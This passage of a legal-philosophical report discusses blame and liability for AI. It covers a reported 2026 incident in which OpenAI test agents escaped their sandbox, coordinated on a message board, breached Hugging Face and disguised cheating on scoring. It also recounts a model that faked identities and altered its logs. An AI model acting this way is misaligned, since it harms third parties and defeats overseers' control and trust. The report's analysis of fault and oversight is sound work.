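# Governing dangerous systems that cannot be blamed: what strict liability, animal law and preventive detention offer for AI

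## What does it mean to say that a dangerous system cannot be blamed?

Blaming someone means holding them morally at fault for what they did. It assumes that they could understand the reasons against doing it and act on them. Many things that hurt people don't fit that assumption, and the law has dealt with them for centuries without relying on blame. Courts order people to pay for accidents they took every reasonable care to avoid, and hold the keepers of dangerous animals responsible for what the animals do. They also confine some people to prevent harm rather than to punish them. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now pursue goals and sometimes do damage along the way. On most accounts, these systems are no more open to blame than an animal is. How much the older law can help in governing them depends partly on what exactly they lack.

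A hungry tiger gets out of its enclosure and kills a passer-by. A person in psychosis is convinced that a neighbour is coming to kill them, and strikes first. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts a real case involving an AI system, which the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute disclosed. During a cyber-security test, Mythos 5, a then-unreleased Anthropic model, looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several fake identities, and tried to trick one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Harm was not the aim in any of the three cases. The tiger was after food, the person was after safety, and the model's deceptions were steps towards completing a task.

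Mythos 5 was working as an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on other computer systems or on the world. Most current agents have a large language model at their core. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes the ordinary software around the model, which supplies memory, planning and tools. The model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. Developers and outside testers run evaluations, usually before release, to find out what a model can do or tends to do.

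### What blame requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person's conduct must have helped to cause the outcome, which in practice means they had some control over events. They must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences. And they must have been free to choose, so people who were coerced, for instance, are usually not blamed.

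These conditions work quite well for ordinary adults but less well for the tiger, which controls its own limbs, has some idea of what a bite does, and attacked without anyone forcing it. But the tiger cannot treat the passer-by's life as a reason to stop. Blame therefore also requires a capacity to respond to moral reasons. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, divides this capacity into three parts: being sensitive to the morally relevant features of a situation, recognising them as moral reasons (and not just as facts about what will get one into trouble), and steering one's own decisions accordingly.

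The person in psychosis probably had this capacity before the episode and may well have it again after treatment. During the attack, the delusion kept them from knowing the facts. Someone who really faced a murderer would have a good reason to strike first, so the failure may lie as much in what the person could know as in any insensitivity to morality.

The best-known explanation of why a missing capacity matters so much comes from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He starts from ordinary resentment, which is a reaction to the attitude behind an injury. If someone accidentally treads on my hand while trying to help me, Strawson observes, it may hurt just as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but I will seriously resent them only in the second case.

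Strawson then looks at the pleas that make resentment fade. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" excuse a particular injury. If we accept such a plea, we still see the person who caused the injury as owing others goodwill, but we don't think he failed to show it this time. "He's only a child" and pleas of severe mental illness are what philosophers now call exemptions. They are offered as reasons to stop treating the person as a target for resentment at all, either for the moment or for good.

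People tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards someone who is exempt from blame. They see someone to manage, treat, cure or train, or perhaps simply to avoid. The attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. One can fight or even negotiate with such a person, but only pretend to quarrel with them. Strawson thought people can also take this attitude towards ordinary adults, as an aid to policy or a rest from the strains of involvement, though they cannot usually keep it up for long. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on people who treat computers as if they were moral agents, so somebody's anger at a machine is poor evidence that the anger is appropriate.

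The difference between an excuse and an exemption matters for the law. A blasting company that took every care has an excuse, but in many places it must still pay for the damage. Its managers can be blamed for what they do in general, but in this case they did nothing wrong. A tiger has an exemption because it cannot be blamed for anything it does. Nobody is to blame in either case, but a rule that makes sense for careful managers, who can read a court judgment and change their plans, may make no sense for a tiger.

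### Danger, goals, moral agency and moral standing

Arguments about AI often treat four properties as one, though they can easily occur separately: being dangerous, pursuing goals, being a moral agent and being a moral patient. Something is dangerous if it is liable to cause harm, even if, like a river in flood, it pursues nothing. Something pursues goals if it selects actions according to whether they bring about some outcome, and adjusts when they do not. A tiger does this, but it is not a moral agent, a being that can bear moral responsibility for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally, whether or not anyone can blame it.

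Many moral patients are not moral agents. A newborn baby is one example, and most people would now say the same of the tiger. It is harder to find a moral agent that is not a moral patient. Semler reports the common view that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but sees no obvious reason why that must be so. Companies are perhaps the best existing candidate. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who holds that companies act freely and are morally responsible for what they do. It would be odd to add that a company can suffer or matters for its own sake.

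A system needs little of a mind to pursue a goal, on the definition by Christian List and Philip Pettit that Dai (2024) discusses in *Beyond Personhood*. An agent must represent how things are, specify how it requires them to be, and be able to act when the two do not match. A simple robot meets this definition. In his later paper, List sets a stricter test for saying that a system chooses. One can describe a thermostat as choosing to switch on the heating because it believes the room is too cold, but a mechanical explanation does just as well. List would speak of choice only where it explains a system's behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. Semler is stricter still and denies that the AI systems of early 2025 were agents at all, arguing that they had no mental states.

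The thin sense is enough for questions about danger. When Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call AI agents self-directed, they mean only that the systems select among possible actions, adjust their plans in response to feedback, and pursue goals without continuous human guidance. Such a system can do harm while pursuing its goal whether or not it has beliefs in some deeper sense. Skill in pursuing goals is therefore also weak evidence that a system can be blamed. List thinks that great apes plausibly act on intentions, have alternatives and control what they do. But he also thinks that non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought, and a being without that capacity cannot be held responsible.

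### Are AI systems moral agents?

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) made an early and radical argument that artificial systems can be moral agents. They count something as an agent if, at a suitable level of description, it changes state in response to its surroundings, can also change state without any stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. On their account, an agent needs no free will or mental states to be morally good or evil. It is good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

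On this proposal, artificial agents are accountable without being responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Floridi and Sanders compare them to dogs. A dog can do good, such as helping to save a life in a search and rescue, or harm, such as wrecking a sofa. People correct or punish a dog that misbehaves, but they do not generally hold it morally responsible. Engineers can likewise modify or delete a program that behaves badly. The proposal is attractive because people do not always have to find a human culprit when complicated software does harm.

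The philosopher Deborah Johnson objects that Floridi and Sanders's proposal draws attention away from the people who design and deploy the software, and leaves open who should make amends for the damage. Semler adds that anyone who wants to redefine moral agency must justify doing so, and finds that existing proposals often fall short. Both objections seem right to the extent that the proposal is about responsibility. But the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, because correcting, modifying or deleting something for what it does means managing it, which is what Strawson's objective attitude involves. Someone could accept Floridi and Sanders's whole proposal without blaming the software in the sense that matters here.

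Most philosophers who keep to the traditional meaning of the term deny that current systems qualify, though for different reasons, some better than others. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that responsibility requires an agent whose acts express commitments. The acts must mean something to the agent, and the agent must be able to own or disown them. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word and then selects one, often with an element of chance. Keshet argues that this kind of chance is not choice, and that models that write out their reasoning before answering are repeating the same process.

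Keshet is right that chance is not choice, but the case for AI agency does not have to rest on chance. Keshet's argument depends mainly on the premise that a model's states have meaning only for the people who interpret them, which Keshet supports with arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad that philosophers have contested for decades. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. It describes a model learning to predict the next word of existing text, but later stages of training commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the kinds that score well. List also borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett a general reply to arguments that a system's mechanical workings rule out agency. A human being consists of cells, none of which understands or chooses anything, so mindless parts cannot by themselves rule out agency in the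 whole.

Semler's argument is stronger because it is based on what ChatGPT's training rewards. Human raters ranked possible answers, and training pushed the model towards the kind they preferred. The model avoids sexist answers because the raters marked them down. If the raters had liked sexist answers, the same training would have produced them. Semler concludes that the system acts, at best, in accordance with moral reasons but not for those reasons.

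How a system got its values does not seem enough to settle whether it can be blamed, since children also learn morals from the approval of the people around them, and a child raised by bigots may well become a bigot. But an adult moral agent can sometimes notice that the people who raised them were wrong, and act on it. Semler found signs of something that might develop into this ability in language models, but nothing reliable or robust.

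Test results also will not settle whether a system can be blamed. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for the right reasons. Ordinary ethics tests measure performance, and a model could do well on them by imitating moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

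Parts of Semler's January 2025 thesis are out of date. For example, it cites evidence that language models struggle to use tools, which is no longer a fair description of AI agents. Dai's doubt that a model which can represent moral judgments may still lack the control to act on them is also less persuasive now that agents can send messages and change files. More recent work still supports the general conclusion. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who considered the newest agents in July 2026, think that current systems lack a sense of justice and a conception of the good, the two capacities that the political philosopher John Rawls took to make someone a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise denies that current language models have moral competence, if that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

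Future systems may be different, though some arguments would exclude them more or less permanently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Véliz's view that computers without sentience are "moral zombies", and Hakli and Mäkelä's view that engineering and programming undermine the autonomy a moral agent needs. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, because a being could act, possess moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without it. List expects that AI systems may eventually become candidates for responsibility. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it may soon be possible to build systems with Rawls's two capacities, but they expect this to happen only if developers deliberately design and train for them. If they are right, there should be some warning, though AI has often developed in ways people did not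 predict.

From here on, this report assumes that AI systems are not moral agents. That assumption looks fairly safe for present systems and much less safe for those of the next decade or two.

If the assumption that AI systems cannot be blamed were wrong, the case for restraining them would change most. Shutting a system down because of what it might do would need something like the justification for locking up a sane adult who has done nothing yet, which is much harder to find than a justification for caging a tiger. The idea of a keeper would also be harder to defend, since owning a moral agent is uncomfortably close to slavery. Rules about who pays for harm would change least, because employers already pay for many of the harms their employees do at work, even though employees are moral agents.

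The assumption leaves open whether AI systems are moral patients. If some are, there is a moral reason against confining or deleting them, as there is against caging a tiger. The assumption also leaves their legal status open. Companies own property, make contracts and get sued, even though philosophers still dispute whether they are moral agents. Fourie separates legal from moral agency for this reason. A legislature could in principle give an AI system some legal standing even if everyone agreed that blaming it made no sense.

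### Three legal responses and a test

When a dangerous thing cannot be blamed, the law has three main responses. It can make someone pay for the harm, put duties on a keeper, or restrain the source of the danger. The first two must fall on a person or company, and with AI it is not obvious which one. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, treats artificial agents as proxies for human beings because they make decisions without continuous human input but cannot bear responsibility for them. An agent might be a proxy for the user who would otherwise have made the decision, or equally for the designers and regulators, who can shape the behaviour of many agents at once. Whether any of these people is also to blame is a separate question, as is whether the threat of a penalty could influence the system itself.

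A good way to decide whether a legal rule should apply to AI is to find the fact that each justification for the rule depends on, and ask whether that fact also holds for AI. This is better than reasoning by resemblance. An AI agent is like a tiger in that it is dangerous and cannot be blamed, but the two differ in so many other ways that the resemblance gives us little reason to apply the law of tigers to AI.

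A rule that keepers must cage their tigers can be justified in at least two ways, each of which depends on a different fact. The first is that cages work, because a tiger is in one place at a time and confining the animal confines the danger. This holds for an AI model only while nobody else has a copy of the weights and the model cannot reach outside systems from where it runs. The justification may therefore carry over to a model on one company's well-guarded servers, but it fails for a model that anyone can download. The second justification is that everybody knows what tigers do, so no keeper can plead surprise. Whether it applies to AI depends on how much developers know, before releasing a model, about what it tends to do. Either justification could apply to a model without the other.

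We also need to ask whether a legal rule's weaknesses would carry over to AI. An order to pay damages, for example, does little to deter a business that could never afford them. Whether AI law would have this weakness depends on how much harm an AI system could do and how much money its developer has.

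## When an AI agent does harm, is some person still to blame?

Even if it makes no sense to blame an AI system for harm, the people who built, tested or used it may deserve blame. Some philosophers have argued that often nobody does, because no person could have foreseen or controlled what the system did. An incident in July 2026 is a good test of that argument because much has become public about what the staff involved knew and when. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when hundreds of them got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

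### The Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test measured how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, to help the company decide what safeguards they needed. OpenAI ran it without many of the protections it puts on its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The tasks were very hard, with 198 of the 898 never solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have been impossible. The agents still rarely gave up.

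The trouble had started two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal server. Agents came to use this server as a message board, and on May 26 one of them reached the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, but decided that the evaluation could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked the server out. The security team tightened access, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

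The attack on Hugging Face followed, peaking between July 11 and 13. California's Attorney General, who has since sued OpenAI, says it lasted roughly two and a half days. At OpenAI's request, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said that they also accessed five customer datasets, but no other models, datasets or applications that customers use (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

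METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce the test answers by cheating, and spent most of their effort making the cheating look like honest work. Hugging Face had thought the agents were looking for the answers, but they attacked it mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. OpenAI later explained that its own version of the scoring never checked how an agent had got its answer, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

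OpenAI did not know this was happening. When Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. On July 19 one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity, and on July 20 its investigators connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21, about a week after the attack had peaked. In the meantime, agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

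On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood published theirs, which OpenAI had asked them to limit to July 7–13. OpenAI has since disclosed other incidents, including two it rated critical but did not find or disclose until months later (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). California alleges that the company has admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has made only 27 of these cases public. OpenAI's August report also left out the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. This is a significant omission for judging human fault, because people chose those instructions.

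### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can adequately foresee or control what some learning machines do.
3. The machines themselves cannot be responsible.
4. So some of the harm that learning machines do is harm for which nobody is responsible.

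Few people would dispute premise 3 for present systems, and premise 1 is close to the conditions of control and knowledge that most accounts of moral responsibility share. Matthias's main contribution was premise 2. When programmers wrote every rule a machine followed, a bad result usually meant that they had made a mistake or that somebody had misused the machine. Programmers of a learning machine set up a training process, and the machine's behavior depends on the data and on its later experience. Matthias was thinking of machines that keep learning while in use. Most current language models do not change their weights in use, but an agent's behavior still depends heavily on what it reads during a task. At Hugging Face, agents read one another's messages and adopted one another's goals.

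Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers did not choose this target, and they may have warned the army that the weapon could choose bad ones. The officer who sent it out did not choose the target either. Punishing the weapon is pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody could fairly answer for these deaths. He argues that a just war requires somebody who can, so using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic, so society would have to live with the gap or change its ideas about responsibility.

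A person may still be to blame because somebody decided to switch the AI agent on. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we still blame them, because they could have decided not to drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility back to an earlier choice that the person did control. On this view, unpredictability makes a developer more blameworthy, because someone who knows they can't predict what a system will do has a strong reason to keep it away from anything it could damage.

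This reply seems right, but it works only if switching the machine on was unreasonable. Hardly anybody has a good reason to drive drunk, whereas developers have a good reason to test dangerous models, since they need to find out what the models can do before releasing them. If a developer contains a model well, watches it closely and stops at the first sign of trouble, it is hard to see what they did wrong, even if the model gets out anyway. And even if a developer did run an unreasonable risk of a break-in, that is a different wrong from breaking in on purpose.

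Other critics think that the gap is rare or harmless. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding people responsible includes practices such as asking them for explanations and demanding that they do better, and that some of these remain available even when outright blame does not fit. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that a gap can sometimes be welcome, because leaving a decision to a machine may spare a person guilt when every option is terrible. That may be true of a hospital with too few beds, but it has little bearing on Hugging Face, which was a bystander to somebody else's test and gained nothing from it.

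The gap argument applies poorly to this incident, because premise 2 is mostly false of it. Probably nobody could have predicted that 700 agents would break into this particular company to fool a scoring program that was not checking, but OpenAI could easily have foreseen that one of its agents might hack somebody. From late May, people there knew that agents under test were reaching the internet when they should not have been. These models were built to be good at hacking and were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards. We normally blame people for harm of a kind they could foresee, even if the details surprise them, as when someone drops bricks from a roof without knowing whom they will hit.

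OpenAI also had a good deal of control. Staff could have stopped the evaluation on June 27 but decided not to. After the July outage, they could have kept it switched off until they understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI admits that it had tools for monitoring agents' written reasoning but was not running them on these evaluations. It says the system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat too favorable, because OpenAI had since improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. But monitoring would not have interfered with the purpose of the test, as restricting what the agents could do might have, so it is hard to think of a good reason for leaving it off.

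It is much less clear which person to blame. The team that saw the message board in May knew something important, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know that the board existed. The people on call on June 27 had an alert but perhaps did not know how it related to earlier events. Each of them may have a partial excuse, although the company as a whole had enough information to act. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this old difficulty in large organisations the problem of many hands. It would have arisen in much the same way if the danger had been a leaking chemical tank rather than an AI agent.

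*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes to make this kind of tracing easier for courts by treating features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it. The system's goals are evidence of what they intended, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could foresee, and the safety measures built around it are evidence of how much care they took. A court would then map how each developer, deployer and user contributed. In the Hugging Face case, this approach works fairly well for judging care, since the missing monitors are good evidence of a lapse. It works less well for judging intention. The agents aimed to deceive the scorer, but OpenAI plainly did not want that, so their goal is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended.

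### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher raises a different problem, about punishment. When something terrible happens, people look for somebody who deserves to suffer for it. As robots do more, they will cause more of such harm. But a robot is not a fit target for punishment, and its makers often will not deserve punishment either, or not nearly as much as the harm seems to call for. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap. Money does not close the gap, because a company can compensate a victim in full without anybody receiving the punishment people wanted.

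Danaher worried that people would respond by finding scapegoats, or would lose respect for a legal system that seemed to let terrible things go unpunished. He also thought the gap might be an opportunity for those who want the law to give up retribution altogether. At OpenAI, the staff who let the evaluation continue on June 27 could become scapegoats because they made an identifiable decision that turned out badly, whereas those who designed the testing programme made many smaller decisions over a long time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person near the end of a chain of automation who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

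Nobody died at Hugging Face, so people probably want retribution less than they would after an attack on a hospital. The plaintiffs in the two civil suits that followed are mostly asking the courts to change what OpenAI does.

### What California law does with the autonomy defence

Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section appears in full in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Defendants may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence of comparative fault, meaning the share of the fault that belongs to other people or organisations.

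Under the section, a plaintiff still has to show that the defendant broke some other law. The section does not make a developer liable for everything its AI does, or treat the AI's acts as the developer's own. It removes most of the appeal to lost control in Matthias's argument but leaves the appeal to lack of foresight. A company cannot defend itself in a Californian court by saying that its agents acted on their own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, and it may use much of the same evidence to do so.

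OpenAI has already used an argument of this kind elsewhere. A woman in Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. California's statute does not govern that case, and causation is quite different there because a human being chose to do the shooting. But the case shows that a defendant who cannot blame the machine's autonomy may still have other defenses, such as arguing that it could not have foreseen the harm.

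### The two lawsuits

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. California's computer crime law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes one to be accessed. LASST alleges that OpenAI did this through its agents, and cites section 1714.46 to block the defense that the agents did the hacking. LASST seeks court orders against further break-ins, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

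LASST faces at least two difficulties. One is that Hugging Face, the obvious victim, has not sued. LASST has to show an injury of its own, and relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the incident. That harm is rather remote, and it fits poorly with section 1714.46, which concerns harm that an AI system allegedly caused "to the plaintiff".

The word "knowingly" may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI says it did not know its agents were inside Hugging Face until a week later. LASST alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But knowing that agents are misbehaving in general may not amount to knowingly causing a particular break-in. Section 1714.46 does not help here, because it deals with who caused the harm, not what anyone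 knew.

LASST also quotes evidence that some agents described the attack in their written reasoning as out of scope and unethical. Courts often attribute employees' knowledge to their employer. Using an agent's written reasoning to supply the missing knowledge in the same way would mean treating it as the company's guilty state of mind, a large step for a system that is not a moral agent. Some agents refused to join in, and one wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical". Another had doubts at first but dropped them when a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Their reasoning shows that moral considerations sometimes affected what they did, but not reliably enough to make the agents suitable targets for blame.

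The state's suit has a better chance of establishing human fault, mainly because it is about what people at OpenAI did and said. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how safely it ran its tests. The state relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It asks for orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits from the alleged practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

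Bonta contrasts "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" with what he calls the simple truth, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Elsewhere in the complaint he says that the models do not behave predictably. Both statements can be true. Because OpenAI could not predict exactly what the agents would do, it could predict that running them behind weak barriers was dangerous. This is a legal form of the tracing reply to Matthias. "Entirely" still looks like an advocate's word, since the sandbox had passed OpenAI's own checks and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. Accounts also conflict on how OpenAI found out. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack, while OpenAI, in its published account, credits its own security alert.

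OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and added safeguards, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The reply has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta both said after the attack that some of their models had hacked real systems during testing. But a company can still be at fault for a failing that others share. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners at the time did not supply them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

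Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. Both plaintiffs' claims are allegations, and many of the most damaging facts still come from OpenAI's own account.

### How talk of "rogue" AI can hide carelessness

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". As far as anyone knows, that is true, but a person may still be at fault. Most ordinary carelessness involves harm that nobody directed. If a nursery worker leaves a gate open and a child wanders into the road, the worker is at fault even though nobody told the child to go.

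Describing AI systems as dangerous things that cannot be blamed is accurate, but it risks drawing attention to the system's strangeness and away from people's decisions, such as the one made on a Saturday in June to let a test continue. Companies may also find the story of a rogue machine convenient because it makes their product sound powerful and their staff sound unlucky. OpenAI could have described only the system's strange behavior, but to its credit it also said that the incident should never have happened and that early signals should have led it to act sooner.

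Hindsight can also make people seem more to blame than they were. After a disaster, the warnings that pointed to it stand out, and people forget the many similar warnings that came to nothing. OpenAI has not said how many other alerts its staff were dealing with in June, so it is hard to judge how bad the decision of June 27 was at the time. The failure to run existing monitors on unusually dangerous tests is easier to criticise, because avoiding it did not require staff to spot one alert among many.

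### What remains after human fault

If OpenAI had taken reasonable care, most of the damage at Hugging Face would probably not have happened. Some of what went wrong is harder to attribute to carelessness. When the first agent reached the internet on May 26, OpenAI had received little warning. If that agent had damaged another company's systems that afternoon, it would have been much harder to find anyone to blame than it was in July.

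The agents' tendencies also come partly from training that nobody fully understands. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers want) as of security. In training, some agents had received rewards after cheating in complicated ways, which may have taught the research model to cheat more. OpenAI found this pattern by rechecking the records with better tools. Perhaps it should have looked sooner, but developers do not yet know how to train such habits out reliably, so we cannot blame them for failing to do so.

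Good precautions also leave some risk. OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it tested them with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. That strengthens the case that the company could have done much better. But a developer that runs a very large number of agents will still see some of them break into systems.

Even when someone is at fault, the fault may be small compared with the harm. A tired engineer who misjudges one alert has made a fairly ordinary mistake, whether the agents go on to copy five datasets or shut down a power grid. The engineer's blame depends mostly on how bad the mistake was, even though the victims' losses depend on what the agents did next. As agents become more capable, more of the total harm is likely to come from cases like this, where a person is somewhat to blame but the loss is far larger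 than they could fairly be made to bear.

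## Why does the law make people pay for harm they took care to avoid?

Under negligence, the ordinary rule of accident law, people pay for harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care. The victims of a careful person bear their own losses. For some dangerous activities, such as blasting rock, the law applies strict liability instead. To get compensation, the neighbours of a blasting site must prove that the blasting caused their damage, but not that anybody was at fault.

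### How much care is reasonable?

A court deciding a negligence case asks whether the defendant behaved as a reasonably careful person would have. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand turned this into a comparison, B < PL (Sykes, 2007, *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*). People are careless if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L).

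Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example with an accident that would cost its victim 100:

| | No care | Moderate care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accident | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected harm | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Cost of care | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Harm and care together | 15 | 13 | 14 |

Moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, so it is worth taking. High care costs another 3 but reduces expected harm by only 2 more. A court following Hand's comparison would therefore require only moderate care. Someone who takes moderate care still has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident, and if it happens, the victim loses 100 and gets no compensation.

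Strict liability doesn't make the person in this example more careful. A strictly liable person bears the whole total in the last row, which is lowest with moderate care. Both rules therefore lead to the same level of care, but they differ in who bears the remaining 10.

Strict liability and negligence lead to different levels of care when courts cannot see what people did. Sykes mentions a driver who may or may not have glanced in the mirror before changing lanes. Nobody can prove afterwards whether the driver looked, so the threat of a negligence suit gives the driver little reason to look. Strict liability does give the driver a reason, because the driver would have to pay for any accident.

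### Rylands v Fletcher and the American tests

The most famous strict liability case concerned a flooded coal mine. Two English mill owners, Rylands and Horrocks, hired an engineer and a contractor to build them a reservoir. The site sat above five old mine shafts filled with soil and rubbish. The water broke through the shafts and ran along disused tunnels into a mine that Fletcher was working. The engineer and contractor had noticed the shafts but did not take enough care over them. The mill owners had taken no personal part in the work and knew of no danger.

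In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, nevertheless made the mill owners pay. The speeches appear in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*. The Lords approved Mr Justice Blackburn's rule, stated in the court below, that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Blackburn thought the rule also covered straying cattle, sewage and chemical fumes. He allowed an excuse if the victim had caused the escape, and perhaps if an act of God had. Lord Cairns added that the use of the land had to be "non-natural", a phrase lawyers have argued about ever since.

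Some American courts rejected Blackburn's rule. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a paper company's steam boiler exploded and flew through several of a neighbour's buildings, and New York's highest court held that the neighbour had to prove negligence. In *Brown v. Collins* (1873), a New Hampshire judge objected that the rule would ruin a man whose carefully tended hearth fire threw out a spark and burned down the neighbourhood. He thought it would put a serious obstacle "in the way of progress and improvement", which is still the most common complaint about strict liability.

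Later courts accepted strict liability for a limited group of activities, which the law calls abnormally dangerous. The usual guides are the Restatements, summaries of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, writes and that courts may adopt. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) gives courts six factors to weigh:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
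- a likelihood that the harm will be great
- an inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care
- the extent to which the activity is not common
- how inappropriate the activity is to the place
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010) cuts these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

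The requirement that the activity be uncommon exempts driving, and can exempt a single gas company whose pipes run under the whole town, as Shavell (2018) points out in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Courts have also treated firework displays as common. Shavell finds no such requirement in other countries and argues that it makes little sense, because if an activity is dangerous enough to justify strict liability when one person in a town does it, strict liability is still justified when a thousand people do. The objection seems right about the danger, but there can be other reasons to treat common activities differently. For example, people often impose the same risk on one another.

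### Indiana Harbor: when care would have been enough

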